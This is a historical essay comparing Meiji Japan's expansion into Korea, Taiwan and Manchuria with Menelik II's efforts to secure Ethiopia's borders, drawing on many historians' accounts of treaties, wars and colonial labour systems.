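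In the Triple Intervention, Russia, Germany and France immediately demanded that Japan return Liaodong, and Japan had to comply. Japan soon lost influence in Korea too. That autumn Japanese agents took part in the murder of Queen Min, which *Korean Perceptions of Japan during the Great Han Empire* explains as a desperate attempt to keep control after the intervention. Her husband, King Kojong, moved into the Russian legation for safety in 1896. Two years later Russia leased Liaodong for itself.

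The war had therefore replaced a weak rival with a strong one and made Russia more interested in the region. According to Paine, Russian newspapers had expected China to win but came to see Japan as a danger to Russia's eastern territories, and the Russian government put huge sums into railways across Manchuria.

Negotiations over Korea and Manchuria followed for several years. On 21 December 1903 the cabinet of Katsura Taro decided to pursue the Manchurian question by diplomacy as far as possible, but to go to war if Russia rejected its terms on Korea (Kato 2007, *What Caused the Russo-Japanese War*). Japan attacked in February 1904.

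Korea had declared itself neutral in January 1904. Japanese troops occupied Seoul anyway, and on 23 February the Korean government signed a protocol agreeing to "place full confidence" in Japan (*Japan–Korea Treaty of February 1904*). The protocol also guaranteed Korea's independence. Japan made Korea a protectorate in November 1905, two months after the peace with Russia, and annexed it in August 1910. By then Russia had accepted Japanese control of Korea. In his rescript on the annexation, the Japanese emperor blamed disorder in Korea for endangering the peace.

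### How the line moved to Manchuria

Yamagata's definition sets no limit on expansion. A country that takes over its line of interest has a new border to defend and another area beyond it from which foreign troops could attack. Once Japan held Korea, that area was Manchuria.

The new border was also harder to defend than the old one. Stein had told Yamagata that about 70,000 standing troops could protect Japan, because no enemy could reach it by land. An invader would have to land near one of a few important ports, and Japan could fortify those. In Korea, Japan gained a long land frontier with China and a short one with Russia.

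Some Japanese leaders had believed they could stop at this frontier. In July 1900 Komura Jutaro, then Japan's minister in Saint Petersburg, suggested that Russia have a free hand in Manchuria and Japan in Korea, according to Nish (1966), in *Korea, Focus of Russo-Japanese Diplomacy (1898-1903)*. The two powers would have compensated each other at the expense of China and Korea. Russia did not take up the idea.

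After 1905 the army planned for war on the mainland. The Imperial Defence Policy of 1907 made attack the basic principle of Japan's defence. It named Russia as the main hypothetical enemy because, Muranaka explains, Russia might try to expand into Korea again. Yet the immediate danger had passed. *A Reconsideration of the "Imperial Defense Policy"* notes that Russian troops left Manchuria faster than Japan had expected. Yamagata still asked for 25 divisions in peacetime. He had asked for seven in 1888, when he was planning to defend only the home islands. General Kodama wanted 19, and the army settled on 20 for the time being. The planners of 1907 also abandoned what the study calls "small imperialism" and gave the army the task of "maintenance and expansion".

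The rise from seven divisions to 25 had other causes too. The war of 1904–05 had shown how many men a modern campaign used up, and the army was competing with the navy for money. But Japan did keep soldiers in Manchuria to protect what it had won. Russia and China also kept soldiers there, and *The China-Russia-Japan Military Balance in Manchuria, 1906–1918* (Asada, 2010) describes a three-way struggle for military supremacy in the region.

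Lone (1989), in *General Katsura Tarō and the Japanese Empire in East Asia, 1874-1913*, argues that overseas possessions needed ever larger forces to defend them, which strained the budget at home and provoked rivals abroad. According to Lone, Katsura, the prime minister who annexed Korea, understood this. Katsura often refused to pay for a bigger army after 1905 and was willing to consider developing Manchuria jointly with the United States. Japanese policy did not stay this cautious, and in 1931 the army set out to conquer all of Manchuria.

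### Security, trade and ideas about Koreans

Paine's security explanation fits the timing of the wars well. Russia announced the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1891 and expected to finish it soon after 1900, when it would be able to move a large army to the Pacific. Japan could not risk a war before it completed its reforms and signed the 1894 treaty with Britain. That left only a few years to settle the Korean question, and Japan attacked China within days of signing the treaty.

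The explanation is weaker on what Japan was trying to protect. *The Meiji Generation*, also by Paine, describes leaders who wanted an empire because every great power had one. They expected theirs to run from Korea into Manchuria and saw Russia as the greatest threat to these ambitions. In this account, a Russian advance endangered Japan's future conquests as well as its home islands, so Japan's fear of Russia is not evidence that its aims were defensive.

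Paine also treats the Triple Intervention as proof that Japan had judged Russia correctly and that Russia meant to shut Japan out of the mainland. But Russia intervened after Japan had taken a fortress on the sea route to Beijing, so its response is weak evidence of what it would have done if Japan had stayed off the mainland.

The cabinet decision of December 1903 is better evidence for the security view, because the ministers were speaking to each other. Kato contrasts it with the public debate, in which politicians, professors and newspapers demanded that Russia leave Manchuria and open it to trade. The government privately considered only Korea worth a war. Ugaki Kazushige, an army officer stationed in Germany, complained in his journal that a dispute over Korea alone would win Japan little foreign sympathy. Kato writes that the war was defensive for Japan if Korea was the cause and imperial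 if Manchuria was. That distinction is too simple, because Japan could also want Korea for imperial reasons. When Komura proposed his exchange in 1900, he argued that the risk of conflict with Russia was holding back Japanese business in Korea.

Duus (1995), in *The Abacus and the Sword*, gives such business a much larger role. He describes a political and a commercial expansion that reinforced each other. Japanese leaders looked for Koreans who would reform the country and cooperate with Japan, and took full control when they failed to find a stable group of them. Meanwhile, thousands of traders and settlers moved to Korea in search of opportunities. They needed political protection, and their presence gave Japan more to protect.

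This helps explain why neutrality lost its appeal. A neutral Korea might have kept Russian guns away from the strait, but it would not have guaranteed Japanese merchants their privileges or settlers their land. In a passage quoted in ahorbinski's online notes on his book, Duus finds "much greater tentativeness in Japanese policy" than one would expect if Japan had been working steadily toward annexation since the 1870s.

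Babicz adds that many Japanese writers regarded Korea as barbaric even before they knew much about it. The educator Fukuzawa Yukichi at first hoped to reform it. He compared Japan to the owner of a stone house who should persuade his neighbour to rebuild a wooden one in stone, so that a fire could not spread. After the failed coup of 1884, he argued instead that Japan should treat its neighbours as Westerners did. The economist Fukuda Tokuzo, who visited Korea in 1903, concluded that its economy was stuck at the stage Japan had reached in the ninth to twelfth centuries, and that Japan had a duty to help it forward.

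The other set of ideas was about kinship. From about 1890, historians such as Hoshino Hisashi argued that Japanese and Koreans had once shared a language and a line of rulers, which made annexation look like the return of a lost branch of the family.

These beliefs do not explain when Japan acted, partly because people drew opposite conclusions from them. In 1875 some writers thought the supposed barbarity of the Koreans was a reason to intervene, and others thought it was a reason to leave them alone. The writer Tarui Tokichi used the idea of a common race to argue for a federation of the two countries. But such beliefs matter more for the last step, from protectorate to annexation, which is the hardest to explain by security. After 1905 Japan already controlled Korea's foreign relations and had troops there, so it needed little more to keep Russia out.

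### How great the Russian danger was

Russia had little prospect of invading the Japanese home islands in 1890. Muranaka puts Russian forces in Siberia and the Far East at about 48,500 men in peacetime, some 20,000 fewer than Japan's standing army, and 85,700 in war. In 1888 Yamagata himself estimated that even a strong naval power could land no more than two divisions in one voyage. He thought Japan could defeat them with two or three of its own before reinforcements arrived.

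The railway changed this less than Yamagata feared. Stein pointed out that an accident anywhere on a single track through empty country would stop all traffic. Even if 30,000 Russian soldiers arrived safely, he wrote, they could not easily overrun Japan. The early line had light rails and wooden bridges, and its freight trains averaged under 15 kilometres an hour. Stein underestimated what it could eventually carry, since about 788,000 Russian soldiers had reached Manchuria by the end of the war of 1904–05. But they would still have needed ships and control of the sea to reach Japan.

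In 1888 Yamagata forecast that the danger to Japan would begin with a war between Britain and Russia over India, rather than an attack on Japan itself. He expected Russia to then seize harbours in Korea for its fleet while Britain attacked Vladivostok, which would bring a war between two great powers close to Japan. His fear was reasonable, because Britain had occupied the Korean island of Komundo during a crisis with Russia over Afghanistan in 1885 and stayed for almost two years.

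A Russian naval base in Korea was also a real possibility. In 1899 and 1900 Russia tried to lease land at Masampo, a fine harbour within 160 miles of Japan. The navy minister, Admiral Tyrtov, wanted the harbour in order to stop Japan from dominating the Pacific, though he preferred to get it by diplomacy and purchase. Other ministers were less interested in Korea. Nish cites a memorandum in which the foreign minister, Muraviev, advised against warlike action there, and a 1901 letter in which the finance minister, Sergei Witte, wrote that a war with Japan over distant Korea could not be justified. But in 1903 the group around Alexander Bezobrazov won the tsar's support for an advance into the Yalu region on Korea's northern border.

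Japan therefore had good reason to worry about Russian warships in a Korean harbour, but much less reason to expect a Russian invasion of Japan itself. Witte explained Japan's attack differently. In April 1895 he told other Russian ministers that all the powers, apparently including Japan, expected China to be partitioned soon. He said Japan had attacked because the railway would improve Russia's chances when that happened.

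### Whether Korea could have stayed neutral

Foreign governments and officials repeatedly proposed making Korea neutral or protecting it jointly. After the mutiny of 1882, the Japanese official Inoue Kowashi suggested that Japan, China, the United States, Britain and Germany protect it together. Van Lieu (2022), in *Of Parts and Wholes*, a review of Sangpil Jin's book on these plans, agrees with Jin that foreign interest was considerable but doubts that the Korean court wanted neutrality in the 1880s. Kim Yunsik, the official whom Jin calls the pioneer of the idea, was still writing in 1892 that Korea's safety depended on staying close to China.

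The main difficulty was that the powers wanted neutrality at different times. In 1885, when China was the dominant power in Seoul, Japan asked for a say in Korean appointments, and the Chinese statesman Li Hongzhang refused. He would have had little reason to accept Yamagata's 1890 plan for joint protection.

By January 1901 the positions had changed. The Russian minister in Tokyo, Alexander Izvolsky, proposed making Korea neutral, and this time Japan put the matter off until Russian troops left Manchuria, which they had occupied during the Boxer uprising in China. According to Nish, Russia wanted neutrality to keep Japanese power out of Korea. Japan was also cautious because Russia would be much stronger in the region once its railway was finished, and might then see no need to keep its promise.

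For a while, a looser arrangement had kept Britain and Russia out of Korea. Britain left Komundo in 1887 after Li told it that Russia had promised him never to occupy Korean land. Koketsu describes this as China acting for Korea, with both powers ignoring the Korean government. The arrangement depended on China's position in Korea, which Japan destroyed in 1894–95.

Japan and Russia came closest to a settlement in December 1901, when the elder statesman Ito Hirobumi visited Saint Petersburg. Ito offered guarantees that Japan would respect Korean independence, would not use Korea as a base against Russia, and would not fortify the coast in a way that closed the strait. Witte replied that Russia would then not object to anything else Japan did in Korea. Russia's written terms were tougher. Japan had to accept Russia's freedom of action in the parts of China bordering Russia and keep its troops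 out of a zone in northern Korea. Ito thought the two sides could still settle the details, but the cabinet in Tokyo had already decided in late November to go ahead with an alliance with Britain.

Under this settlement, Russia would have left Korea to Japanese control, which would have spared Japan a war but not made Korea truly neutral. Korea's own efforts came late. In 1904 its representative in London, Yi Hanung, asked Britain to guarantee Korean territory, arguing that a war in East Asia could upset the peace in Europe. The British government distrusted Korea's neutrality, partly because Korea had been slow to check Russia by opening the Yalu to foreign trade. A study of British policy, *실현되지 않은 기대* ("Unfulfilled Expectations"), finds that Britain thought Korea had failed to modernise and that Japan should control it. Korea now had no strong power willing to guarantee its neutrality.

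Historians still disagree about whether Japan and Russia could have avoided the war. Kato cites Chiba Isao's finding that even Katsura and Komura, long seen as the war party, hoped for an agreement until the end of 1903. Hirono Yoshihiko is more pessimistic. In his account, Russia gradually reduced its demands over Korea during the talks, but the two governments had never agreed on what rights Russia had there.

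## Conquest as a way to be recognised as a power: Taiwan and Ethiopia's borders

Japan wanted Taiwan even though the island, unlike Korea, did not lie on a possible Russian invasion route to Japan. It may have wanted Taiwan partly for international standing. In the late nineteenth century, European governments treated each other as sovereign, but claimed a right to impose treaties on countries they considered uncivilised and to take their land. Suzuki (2005), in *China, Japan, and the Janus-Faced European International Society*, argues that Japanese leaders noticed this difference in treatment and concluded that a civilised state was expected to civilise others, by force if necessary.

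If they were right, conquest could protect a threatened state even when the land was poor and strategically useless. Owning a colony might persuade the powers that the state belonged among those doing the partitioning. It might also give the state something to bargain with, because a state with possessions near those of another power can offer to leave that power's possessions alone in return for the same favour. These effects can be partly distinguished by their timing, since recognition should raise a country's standing soon after the conquest, while a bargain has to wait until another power wants something in return.

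### The expedition to Taiwan in 1874

Meiji Japan's first overseas campaign began with a shipwreck in 1871, when a storm drove 66 people from the Ryukyu Islands to southern Taiwan and indigenous villagers killed 54 of them. The Ryukyus were a kingdom that paid tribute to both China and Japan. Taiwan belonged to China, but Chinese officials hardly governed the mountains where the killings took place. The older East Asian order allowed a king to have two overlords and an empire to leave people at its edge ungoverned, but Western international law allowed neither. *From Wet Diplomacy to Scorched Earth* (Barclay, 2017) describes the killings as putting the two systems on a collision course.

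Charles LeGendre, a former American consul in the Chinese port of Amoy, showed the Japanese government how to use this. He had sought compensation for Americans killed on Taiwan, and had argued that China could not claim sovereignty over people it made no effort to govern. The foreign minister, Soejima Taneomi, hired him as an adviser in 1872. LeGendre drew up plans to colonise the island's east coast and advised Japan to present the expedition as punishment for the killings, though its "real object" would be to annex the indigenous territory.

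Soejima went to Beijing in 1873, travelling in Western-style gunboats with Japanese crews, and refused to kowtow to the emperor. On 21 June his colleague Yanagiwara Sakimitsu abruptly asked Chinese officials what they intended to do about the killers. They replied that China ruled some of Taiwan's indigenous people but that others were beyond its control. They added that the Ryukyus were China's tributary and that they had not known the matter concerned Japan. Soejima reported to Tokyo only the part of this reply that helped Japan's case.

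Japan had faced this kind of argument itself. In 1862 the British minister told Japan that the Bonin Islands, south of Tokyo, were British because they were uninhabited when Britain claimed them. His successor, Harry Parkes, later remarked that if being close to a place were enough to own it, the Ryukyus might belong to China. Japanese officials therefore had a defensive reason to turn vague claims into clear ones before somebody else did.

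*Taiwan Expedition of 1874*, from Samurai Archives, puts the force at about 3,600 soldiers. They landed in May and had forced the villagers to surrender by July. The government had set up an office for the campaign, officially called the "Colonization Office" in English, and planned to station military colonists along the east coast. At home, woodblock prints showed Japanese soldiers with Western clothes and haircuts fighting cannibals, though there was little evidence of cannibalism. Suzuki draws here on the historian Robert Eskildsen, who calls the expedition "mimetic imperialism". Eskildsen argues that by exaggerating the savagery of the Taiwanese, the Japanese press removed the middle ground between savage and civilised, where Westerners might have placed Japan next to China. *Transplanting the Flower of Civilization* (2012) adds that the press was also fascinated by an orphaned indigenous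 girl whom the troops captured and tried to assimilate. Her story suggested that Japan could improve people it considered savages.

Historians have explained the expedition in several other ways. Leonard Gordon saw it as a failed attempt to found a colony. Marlene Mayo thought the government needed an outlet for angry samurai after it cancelled the mission to Korea. Suzuki rightly objects that the plans for Taiwan were older than the unrest, but the unrest may still explain the timing. Samurai rebelled in Saga on 3 February 1874, and the cabinet approved the expedition three days later. *Transforming Empire in Japan and East Asia* (Eskildsen, 2019) connects the two by treating the expedition as part of how the new government consolidated its power at home.

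The evidence that Japan sought status is weaker than the evidence that it had a colonial plan. Suzuki relies heavily on Japanese officials' legal language, but a government that only wanted to keep foreigners from interfering would have used the same language. The expedition also did not impress Western diplomats, who demanded that their countries' ships and advisers withdraw from it. Parkes wrote in April 1874 that Japan was making "a false step" in order "to gratify national conceit".

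The expedition strengthened Japan's claim to the Ryukyus. In October 1874 China agreed to pay an indemnity and accepted a text that described the victims as Japanese subjects, and Japan withdrew its troops. Both China and the Ryukyuan monarchy contested Japanese sovereignty over the islands for many years, as Eskildsen points out in *Whither East Asia*, correcting the claim sometimes made that China recognised it in this agreement. Japan settled the dispute by force. In 1875 it ordered King Sho Tai to stop sending tribute to China. In March 1879 it threatened him with troops and made him leave his palace, and on 4 April it announced that his kingdom was now Okinawa Prefecture.

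The Ryukyuans had tried to protect themselves through diplomatic recognition. Their kingdom had signed its own treaties with the United States, France and the Netherlands in the 1850s, and its officials in Tokyo appealed to all three legations for help. The Japanese government found out, closed their residence and sped up the annexation. No Western power stopped it. The treaties were of little use because the kingdom was small and had no army and nothing the Western powers wanted.

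### Fukuzawa's essay on leaving Asia

On 16 March 1885, Fukuzawa Yukichi published the best-known argument for moving Japan from one group of countries to the other. As translated in *Meiji Japan through Contemporary Sources*, he compared Western civilisation to the measles epidemic that had just reached Tokyo from Nagasaki. He argued that nobody could keep Western civilisation out, and that a wise man would help it spread because it did more good than harm. He said China and Korea were trying to escape it by shutting themselves in a room, where they would suffocate. He expected other countries to divide up their territory within a few years unless they reformed as Japan had.

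He also worried about Japan's reputation. Westerners tended to judge the three countries alike, so when they found China's government lawless, they assumed Japan's was too. He compared Japan to a decent family whose virtue went unnoticed because its neighbours were foolish and violent. He argued that Japan could not wait for its neighbours to improve, and should leave them, join the West and "behave towards them as the Westerners do".

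Fukuzawa did not ask for a colony in this essay, and a country could follow most of his advice by reforming its laws and keeping its distance from China. But he also advised treating China and Korea as Westerners did, and Westerners used gunboats and unequal treaties, so his advice left plenty of room for conquest. Suzuki takes the essay as a sign that educated Japanese had begun to see Asia as Europeans did, though he notes that Fukuzawa was inconsistent about the use of force.

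Hanabusa Yoshimoto, Japan's minister in Russia, had been more direct the year before. While France was fighting China over Vietnam, he asked the foreign minister whether the most civilised Asians should "join the Europeans in developing barbarous lands", and called for Japan to occupy Taiwan before France did. He was reasoning as a junior partner, a weaker party that helps a stronger conqueror take from a third in return for safety or a share. His proposal was also meant to keep France off an island close to Japan's southern border.

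### Treaty revision came before the victories

Nine days before the fighting with China began, Britain agreed to close its courts in Japan, though not for at least five years. This timing suggests that conquest was not what ended the unequal treaties and gained Japan equality.

In return, the *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation* (text in "The World and Japan" Database) let British subjects live, travel and trade anywhere in Japan instead of only in the treaty ports. Japan also promised to join the international conventions on patents and copyright before the courts closed. The treaty took effect on 17 July 1899, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between the United Kingdom and Japan*.

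Paine attributes the British concession to legal and political reform. Japan had issued a new penal code in 1880, formed a cabinet in 1885 and adopted a constitution in 1889, and its new civil code was due to be in force by 1899. The long delay written into the treaty fits this explanation, since it gave Japan time to bring the codes into force before British subjects had to rely on them.

Britain and Japan exchanged ratifications of their treaty on 25 August 1894, three weeks before Japan's first great victories. Many Western observers still expected China to win that month, so Britain was not rewarding military strength that it could already foresee. Skřivan and Skřivan (2016) cite one observer who called the Chinese naval base at Weihaiwei impregnable, and a *New York Times* headline of 13 August that read "China's Defeat Impossible".

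People soon forgot that Britain had revised its treaty before Japan's victories. An American newspaper article, Utah Digital Newspapers' *The Anglo Japanese Treaty*, presented the revision as following news of them. The war may well have hurried other governments. The United States signed its own revised treaty on 22 November 1894, the day after Port Arthur fell, and Busselle, in *The United States and the Sino-Japanese War 1894-1895*, finds that the victories made American leaders reassess Japan. But Britain had already set a precedent, and the remaining powers would probably have followed it without a war.

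Japan regained full control of its tariffs later, in 1911. Until then, the 1894 agreement fixed its duties on many British goods at between 5 and 15 per cent. The treaty ran for twelve years from 1899, and either side could then end it, together with its tariff, by giving a year's notice. July 1911 was therefore the earliest date Japan could end it, and Britain had agreed to that date before Japan had won any war. The papers published with Cortazzi's *The First Treaties with Japan (1853-1868)* connect Japan's success with the confidence that followed the war with Russia, but the treaty's terms are a simpler explanation for the date.

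### What Taiwan and the victories added

China ceded Taiwan to Japan in April 1895. Within a week, Russia, Germany and France pressed Japan to give up the Liaodong Peninsula in the Triple Intervention, which suggests that gaining a colony was not enough for them to treat Japan as one of the dividing powers. They let Japan keep Taiwan, which did not obstruct their plans for northern China.

The war did change Japan's position in China. A commercial treaty of July 1896 exempted Japanese subjects there from Chinese courts, as Westerners already were. For the next three years, Japanese consuls tried Japanese subjects in China while British consuls still tried British subjects in Japan. The powers also had a reason to welcome Japan as a fellow treaty power, because Japan had won the right to open factories in Chinese ports in the peace treaty, and their most-favoured-nation clauses gave them the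 same right.

Opinion of Japan rose with its victories, well before it owned Taiwan. About two months into the war, a Moscow newspaper quoted by Paine wrote that Japan had acquired the status of an important eastern power "for which she had been striving". The art critic Okakura Kakuzo later wrote more bitterly, in a passage quoted in *The Meiji Generation*, that the average Westerner had thought Japan barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, and "calls her civilised since she began to commit wholesale slaughter" in Manchuria. Okakura was describing the effect of winning battles. Japan gained colonies through its victories, so the effect of the colonies is hard to isolate, but nobody in these accounts seems to have admired Japan for owning Taiwan.

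The Anglo-Japanese alliance of January 1902 was the clearest sign that Japan now counted as a power. Each ally promised to stay neutral if the other fought one enemy, and to join in if a second enemy entered the war. This made another Triple Intervention much harder. Britain needed a navy in East Asia that it did not have to pay for. Paine attributes Britain's decision to form the alliance to the rising cost of defending its empire and the general belief that Japan was strong.

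Three understandings in 1905 came closer to an exchange of possessions:

- **The United States, July:** Prime Minister Katsura told William Howard Taft, the American secretary of war, that Japan had no designs on the Philippines. Taft said that in his opinion Japan should control Korea's foreign relations. This was a recorded conversation and not a treaty.
- **Britain, August:** The renewed alliance accepted Japan's right to control and "protect" Korea. Japan accepted Britain's right to defend the frontier of India.
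- **Russia, September:** In the peace treaty signed at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, Russia acknowledged that Japan had paramount interests in Korea.

In these agreements, governments did use their holdings to bargain. Katsura's promise about the Philippines had value because Japan had just destroyed a Russian fleet, and probably also because Japan held Taiwan, the nearest large island to the north. Korea had no part in any of the agreements. Ten years after taking its first large colony, Japan had become one of the governments that decided other countries' futures without including them. It did so only once it could offer the other governments something they wanted.

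### Menelik's circular of 1891

Menelik asked for the same standing much earlier in his dealings with Europe. On 10 April 1891 he sent the European rulers a circular letter describing Ethiopia's borders. The border he described began at Arafale on the Red Sea and ran west across the plateau, through Gedaref, to the Blue Nile at Karkoj. From there it ran to the junction of the Sobat and the White Nile, then south to Lake Rudolf (now Lake Turkana). In the east he included the Borana and Arsi Oromo, the Ogaden and several Somali peoples near the Gulf of Aden. His armies had not yet reached much of this land.

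He added that, if God gave him life and strength, he would restore Ethiopia's ancient frontiers as far as Khartoum and Lake Nyanza (Lake Victoria). He described Ethiopia as a Christian island in a sea of pagans. If distant powers came to partition Africa, he wrote, "I do not intend to be an indifferent spectator". He presented himself as a Christian ruler with historic rights and asked for his share, without objecting to partition itself. He also asked for some of the coast, which he hoped the Christian powers would return to him.

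They took little notice. Britain and Italy were then dividing north-east Africa into spheres of influence, and their protocols of 24 March and 15 April 1891 put Ethiopia in Italy's. Marcus (1966), in *The Foreign Policy of the Emperor Menelik 1896–1898*, found that official British maps labelled the country "The Italian Sphere of Influence" until 1896, when officials crossed this out and wrote "Abyssinian Boundaries".

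Menelik had already conquered Arsi, Harar and the Oromo south-west when he wrote the circular, but only his later victory over Italy at Adwa persuaded the British to change the label. Italy recognised Ethiopia's full independence in October 1896. Marcus notes that Menelik had proposed a treaty to France in March 1895, when he wanted help against the Italian claim. France signed agreements with him in January 1897, after he had beaten Italy without that help.

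### Garrisons and border treaties

Adwa made the powers willing to negotiate but did not settle the borders, so Menelik tried to occupy as much of the land he claimed as he could before the powers did. Between 1897 and 1898 he sent his cousin Makonnen to Beni Shangul in the west, Wolde Giyorgis to Lake Rudolf and Tessema Nadew towards the White Nile. Alexander Bulatovich, a Russian cavalry officer, accompanied the army to Lake Rudolf and described the march in a book that Seltzer Books published in English. In the conquered south, soldiers held the land from fortified settlements called *katama*, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Menelik II*.

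Ethiopia had much less of a presence in other areas it claimed. *The Foreign Policy of the Negus Menelik, 1896–1898* (Sanderson, 1964) mentions an Ethiopian mission to Roseires, on the Blue Nile, of two officials, a guide and five servants. Tessema's column reached the White Nile in June 1898, but fever forced it to turn back. Roseires and the Sobat junction both ended up in Sudan, while Ethiopia kept much of Beni Shangul.

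In 1897 Menelik used the rivalry between France and Britain. On 20 March he signed a border treaty with France and a second convention about the White Nile, which France hoped to reach before Britain. On 14 May he signed a treaty with the British envoy, Rennell Rodd. Britain was fighting the Mahdist state in Sudan, and Menelik declared the Mahdists his enemies and promised to stop arms from reaching them, but in private he was on good terms with their ruler, the Khalifa. Sanderson argues that Menelik wanted the Khalifa to win, because a British conquest of Sudan might lead to an attack on Ethiopia, and that his officials sabotaged the French expeditions he had promised to help. Marcus thinks he had no fixed preference and avoided committing himself until he knew who would win, but on either view he did not trust the recognition he had just obtained.

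Menelik had also learned from the Treaty of Wuchale. In *The Emperor Menelek to Mr. Rodd*, a letter printed in The Hongkong Government Gazette, he explained that none of his interpreters knew English well enough to compare the two versions of the British treaty, so he enclosed a French translation to settle any disagreement. The day before signing, he had written to Rodd again about his borders, and Marcus cites that letter for the Amharic text of the 1891 circular.

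Rodd conceded land where Somali clans had accepted British protection in the 1880s. Treaty papers published by the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, show that he asked Menelik for an assurance that these people would lose nothing by the "transfer" of authority over them. The Somalis had no say in the transfer. For them, Menelik was one of the rulers dividing Africa, a role he had asked for in 1891.

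The later treaties settled most of the remaining borders. Compared with what he had claimed in the circular, Menelik did best in the south and east and worst along the Nile and the coast.

| Area | What Menelik claimed in 1891 | What the treaties gave him |
|---|---|---|
| Eritrean plateau | Halai, Digsa and Gura | None of these; the border followed the Mareb, Belesa and Muna rivers (Italy, 1900) |
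| Sudan, north-west | Gedaref, and the Blue Nile at Karkoj | Neither (Britain, 1902) |
| Sudan, west | Land as far as the White Nile | Much of Beni Shangul, but no land on the White Nile (Britain, 1902) |
| South | The Borana country and land as far as Lake Rudolf | Part of the Borana country and the northern end of the lake (Britain, 1907) |
| South-east | Arsi and the Ogaden | Arsi and most of the Ogaden (Britain, 1897; Italy, 1908) |
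| Gulf of Aden | The lands of the Issa, Gadabursi and Habr Awal Somalis | Some inland areas (France and Britain, 1897) |
| Red Sea | Lake Assal and the coast north to Arafale | No coast; Italy kept a strip 60 kilometres wide (1908) |

Garrisons explain much of this, but not all of it. In the Ogaden, Ethiopian power still consisted largely of raids from Harar, and the treaties gave Menelik more land than he controlled. On the Eritrean plateau he gave up land he had claimed, even though he had defeated the Italian army. In the 1902 treaty with Britain, he also promised to get the agreement of Britain and the Sudanese government before building anything on the Blue Nile, Lake Tana or the Sobat that would stop the flow of water.

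### The agreement of 1906

By 1906 Menelik was ill, and European diplomats in Addis Ababa expected his empire to break up when he died. According to TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*, Britain, France and Italy, which he had played against each other for years, began to cooperate.

Menelik himself had encouraged the powers to reach an agreement. France controlled the railway from Djibouti, which had reached Dire Dawa, near Harar. According to an October 1906 news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, he had told the powers in April to agree on making the line international, or he would end it at Dire Dawa and build the rest himself. The three governments reached an agreement in July, but it covered far more than the railway.

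The text, published by the Office of the Historian (1906) at the American State Department, began with a promise to keep Ethiopia intact. The three powers would not interfere in a succession dispute, except to protect their legations, foreigners and common interests, and none of them would act without the other two. They also agreed on what each would protect if the existing order broke down:

- Britain would look after the Nile basin, and above all the water.
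- Italy would have the land behind Eritrea and Italian Somaliland, and a connection between the two colonies running west of Addis Ababa.
- France would have the land behind its port at Djibouti and the zone along the railway to the capital.

Italy's connection would have cut the country in two. The agreements listed as defining the existing order included both Menelik's own border treaties and the Anglo-Italian protocols of 1891, which had placed Ethiopia in Italy's sphere of influence. Another clause stated that none of these agreements infringed his sovereign rights.

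The three governments showed Menelik the agreement after they had negotiated it. In July 1906 Charles Dilke, a member of the British Parliament, asked whether Britain had obtained the emperor's consent to the railway arrangements (Hansard, 1906). On 1 November another member asked whether Menelik was still withholding his consent to the agreement, and the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, answered that its validity did not depend on that (Hansard, 1906). According to a reply in Parliament on 10 December, Menelik had thanked the three governments for promising to respect Ethiopia's independence and insisted that the agreement must not limit his sovereign rights in any way (Hansard, 1906). The three governments signed it on 13 December.

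The agreement gave Ethiopia some protection, because each power had promised the other two not to act alone. But Poland had the same kind of protection until its neighbours agreed on their shares, and these three powers had already listed theirs. Japan had been a party to similar bargains over Korea the year before. Ethiopia had land, borders and treaties, but no navy or distant possessions that would make the other powers need its consent.

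On the same day, the three powers signed a second agreement, to control arms imports into Ethiopia (*Ambassador McCormick to the Secretary of State*). France, which had refused to cut off Menelik's supply in 1888, now joined Britain and Italy in regulating it.

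## What the conquered peoples lived under

By 1908 Menelik had treaties covering most of his borders, but he had little cash to pay the soldiers who held the land within them. In much of the south, the state assigned soldiers farmers to support them instead of paying a salary. By 1900 most of the state's revenue also came from the south, and northern peasants paid less than before. Japan paid its soldiers and police in money, some of which it raised by surveying and taxing the fields of Taiwan and Korea.

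### The neftenya-gabbar system

A *neftenya* ("rifleman") was a soldier-settler who received land and local labour in the conquered south. A *gabbar* was a local farmer who owed tribute and labour to a neftenya or the state. Officials counted the farming households in a district and divided them among the soldiers by rank. In Illubabor, in the south-west, an ordinary soldier received five to ten households and a *dejazmach*, a senior commander, received 1,000. According to Lozano Alonso, some grants were hereditary, while the emperor could take others back.

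The farmers usually stayed on their land, but they owed the soldier much of their time and produce. *'Eating A Country'* (Dinka, 2022) lists what a gabbar owed after 1917 in Qellem, an Oromo province on the Sudanese border. The title is what soldiers there called being posted to the south.

- Every month he paid four thalers and five *qunna* (a local measure) of grain, peas or beans.
- He worked two days a week for the soldier, who sometimes demanded cash instead.
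- He built houses and fences, fed horses and mules, and supplied extra food when the soldier travelled.
- His wife ground grain and fetched firewood, and his younger children worked at the soldier's house.
- He still owed the state its own tax.

This came to 48 thalers and about a hundred days of work a year. Some Oromo notables in Qellem later won the right to keep gabbar of their own. These notables took a quarter of the harvest, one thaler and a day or two of labour a year, and farmers fled to their land to escape the soldiers. The system also damaged the farming it depended on. Oromo households had relied on *daboo*, in which ten to forty neighbours worked on one family's land for a day, and this stopped when officials assigned the neighbours to different soldiers.

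A farmer with a complaint had little chance of a fair hearing. The landholder was also the local judge, and Lozano Alonso reports that many of these judges took bribes. The governor ranked above the landholder, and his own soldiers lived off the gabbar.

A lawsuit in Qellem shows how such a governor decided. The province had escaped the system until 1908 because its Oromo ruler, Jote Tullu, had submitted to Menelik on terms. After the government removed him for good in 1917, a new governor arrived with 7,000 to 8,000 soldiers, and nearly 9,000 peasants fled to the Begi highlands. In February 1921 notables and peasants sued together. They argued that their fathers had carried guns for the empire on its march to the White Nile in 1898, so they were neftenya too. The soldiers answered that those men had served Jote and not the emperor, and that "since we were given your land, you have to serve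 us". The governor ruled against the peasants. He freed only the notables who had recruited men for the march, and he needed their help to run the province. The system lasted in Qellem until 1932–33, when violence had again made the province almost ungovernable.

Qellem's figures come from a late and harsh version of the system, so they may not fit other provinces in the 1890s. Reta (2023), in *From Qurt Gǝbr to Yäquṭǝr Gäbbar*, describes a change in Wolaita from a fixed tribute after the conquest to a more oppressive gabbar system. Among the Gedeo, further south, landlords and tenants gradually replaced neftenya and gabbar after 1941, according to Tesfaye-Aragaw. The state never introduced the system in most of the dry lowlands, where herders were hard to control. It raided the herders for livestock instead. Jimma, which had submitted early, kept its own king.

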